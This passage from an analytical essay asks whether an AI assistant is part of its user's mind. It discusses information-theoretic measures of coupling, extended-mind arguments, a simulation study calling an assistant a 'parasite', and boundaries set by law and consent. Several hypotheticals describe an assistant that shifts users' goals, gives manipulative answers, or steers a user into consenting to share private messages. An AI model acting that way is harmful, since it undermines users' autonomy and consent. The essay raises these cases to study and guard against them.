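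For users, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a measure that needs no access to thoughts. It uses how often people achieve the goal they pursue, P̄, and how often they would achieve it by chance, c:

P̄ log₂(P̄/c) + (1 − P̄) log₂((1 − P̄)/(1 − c))

This is a lower bound on the information between goals and outcomes. With four possible goals, a chance success rate of 25% and an actual success rate of 80%, the bound is 0.96 bits. It falls to 0 if the actual rate falls to 25%, but rises to 0.415 bits if people never achieve their goal, because consistent failure is also informative. A monitor should therefore report the success rate alongside the bound. Someone also has to label what each user was trying to do, and a user whose goals the assistant has changed may appear to be succeeding.

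### Is the assistant part of the user?

So far the assistant has counted as part of the environment. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, a man with memory loss relies on a notebook much as other people rely on memory. Their conditions, as summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), are that the tool must be reliably available and easy to access, and that its user must automatically endorse its contents. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) use Markov blankets to defend a related view, that the mind's boundary sometimes includes things outside the body.

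The condition of automatic endorsement is awkward when applied to AI, because it would count an assistant as part of the minds of its most dependent users but not of those who check its answers. In the example of the yes-or-no opinion, automatic endorsement means that q is close to 1. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* identifies such endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong, and concludes that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it rather than extending their mind.

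Including the assistant within the user's boundary also changes what counts as interference. Its advice becomes part of the user's own thinking, so even a manipulative answer comes from inside the boundary. If the company replaces the model, it alters part of the user's mind. A notebook raises both problems to a lesser degree, because its contents normally change only when its owner writes in it.

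*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that a company that systematically disrupts an assistant's support for someone's reasoning needs a justification proportionate to what it cuts off, whether or not the assistant is part of that person's mind. This seems the better argument, because it protects dependent users from sudden withdrawal without treating the assistant's influence on them as their own.

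In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure whether a user and an AI form one individual in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues. They simulated a user, a machine and an environment, each with two possible states, used a learning algorithm to choose the user's prompts, and repeated each experiment 50 times. When the machine strongly influenced the user but changed slowly, the entropy of the whole system fell while the mutual information between user and machine stayed high. They interpret this as the user and machine acting as a cohesive unit.

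The result shows coupling, a weaker property than individuality. Hu-Bolz and Stovold report how much information the user and machine share with each other, while A\* for the pair would compare the pair's present state with its next one. They also define a conditional version, which is the information that the next states of user and machine share once all the present states are known. In their model only the prompt can affect both next states in the same round, so this version measures the effect of a common cause.

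In another setting, Hu-Bolz and Stovold found that transfer entropy was much larger from user to machine than from machine to user, and they call the machine a parasite. But they had set the machine's influence on the user close to zero, so we should expect some asymmetry. One-way information flow also doesn't imply harm, since a thermometer receives information from the weather without harming it. To show parasitism, they would need evidence that the user had become worse at managing without the machine, which is the danger they describe at the start. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated the model with data from real people, and they plan user studies.

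Two other recent papers cover parts of the question. *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) uses transfer entropy to measure how a robot's actions influence people's responses, but it assumes from the start that the human and the robot are separate systems. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that an AI goes from modelling a user's thinking to forming part of it when the two adapt to each other, the AI performs the same function as the mental process it replaces, and they are causally coupled. The paper derives five testable predictions. It says that anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism, the view that a mental process is defined by its function, or identify something testable that such a system still lacks.

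An experimenter could test the coupling by varying an assistant's answers at random and watching what users do next. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) sets out a general method of this kind for living systems and warns against relying on averages. If half of all users only influence their assistant and the other half are only influenced by it, the average influence is positive in both directions although no user has a two-way relationship.

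### Boundaries set by consent and law

The alternative is to *stipulate* the boundary by deciding that each human being is a person with certain protections, regardless of the value of any measure. The user with q = 0.9 then has the same rights as the user with q = 0, and so does the job applicant who appears in no log. Measurement can still be useful within such a boundary. For example, a fall in a user's A\* from 1 to 0.007 bits would be a reason to investigate the assistant, but the user would keep the same protections.

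The Belmont Report, a set of ethical principles for research on human subjects, makes respect for autonomy a basic principle without first scoring each person's autonomy. Critch cites it as a model of how science, a powerful non-human institution, should treat people. A commenter on the dialogue with davidad points out that developers could build AI systems around boundaries the law already protects, such as property and the powers of local governments, which vary with culture and local law. The same commenter lists questions that measuring information flow is unlikely to settle, such as when a baby acquires its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol someone may serve a guest.

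Lawmakers could also combine stated requirements with a computed boundary, as Possati does for cups. But Possati finds that a gradual change in the requirements can make the computed boundary jump from one type to another. Such a boundary would be a poor basis for rights, because a small amendment could suddenly remove something from a person's protection.

Consent solves the problem of the surgeon's blade, but an influential assistant can weaken it. Suppose the assistant asks the user with q = 0.9 to share their private messages and recommends saying yes. The recommendation raises the user's chance of agreeing from 50% to 95%. The user's consent is better evidence of what they want if someone else asks for it before the assistant gives advice.
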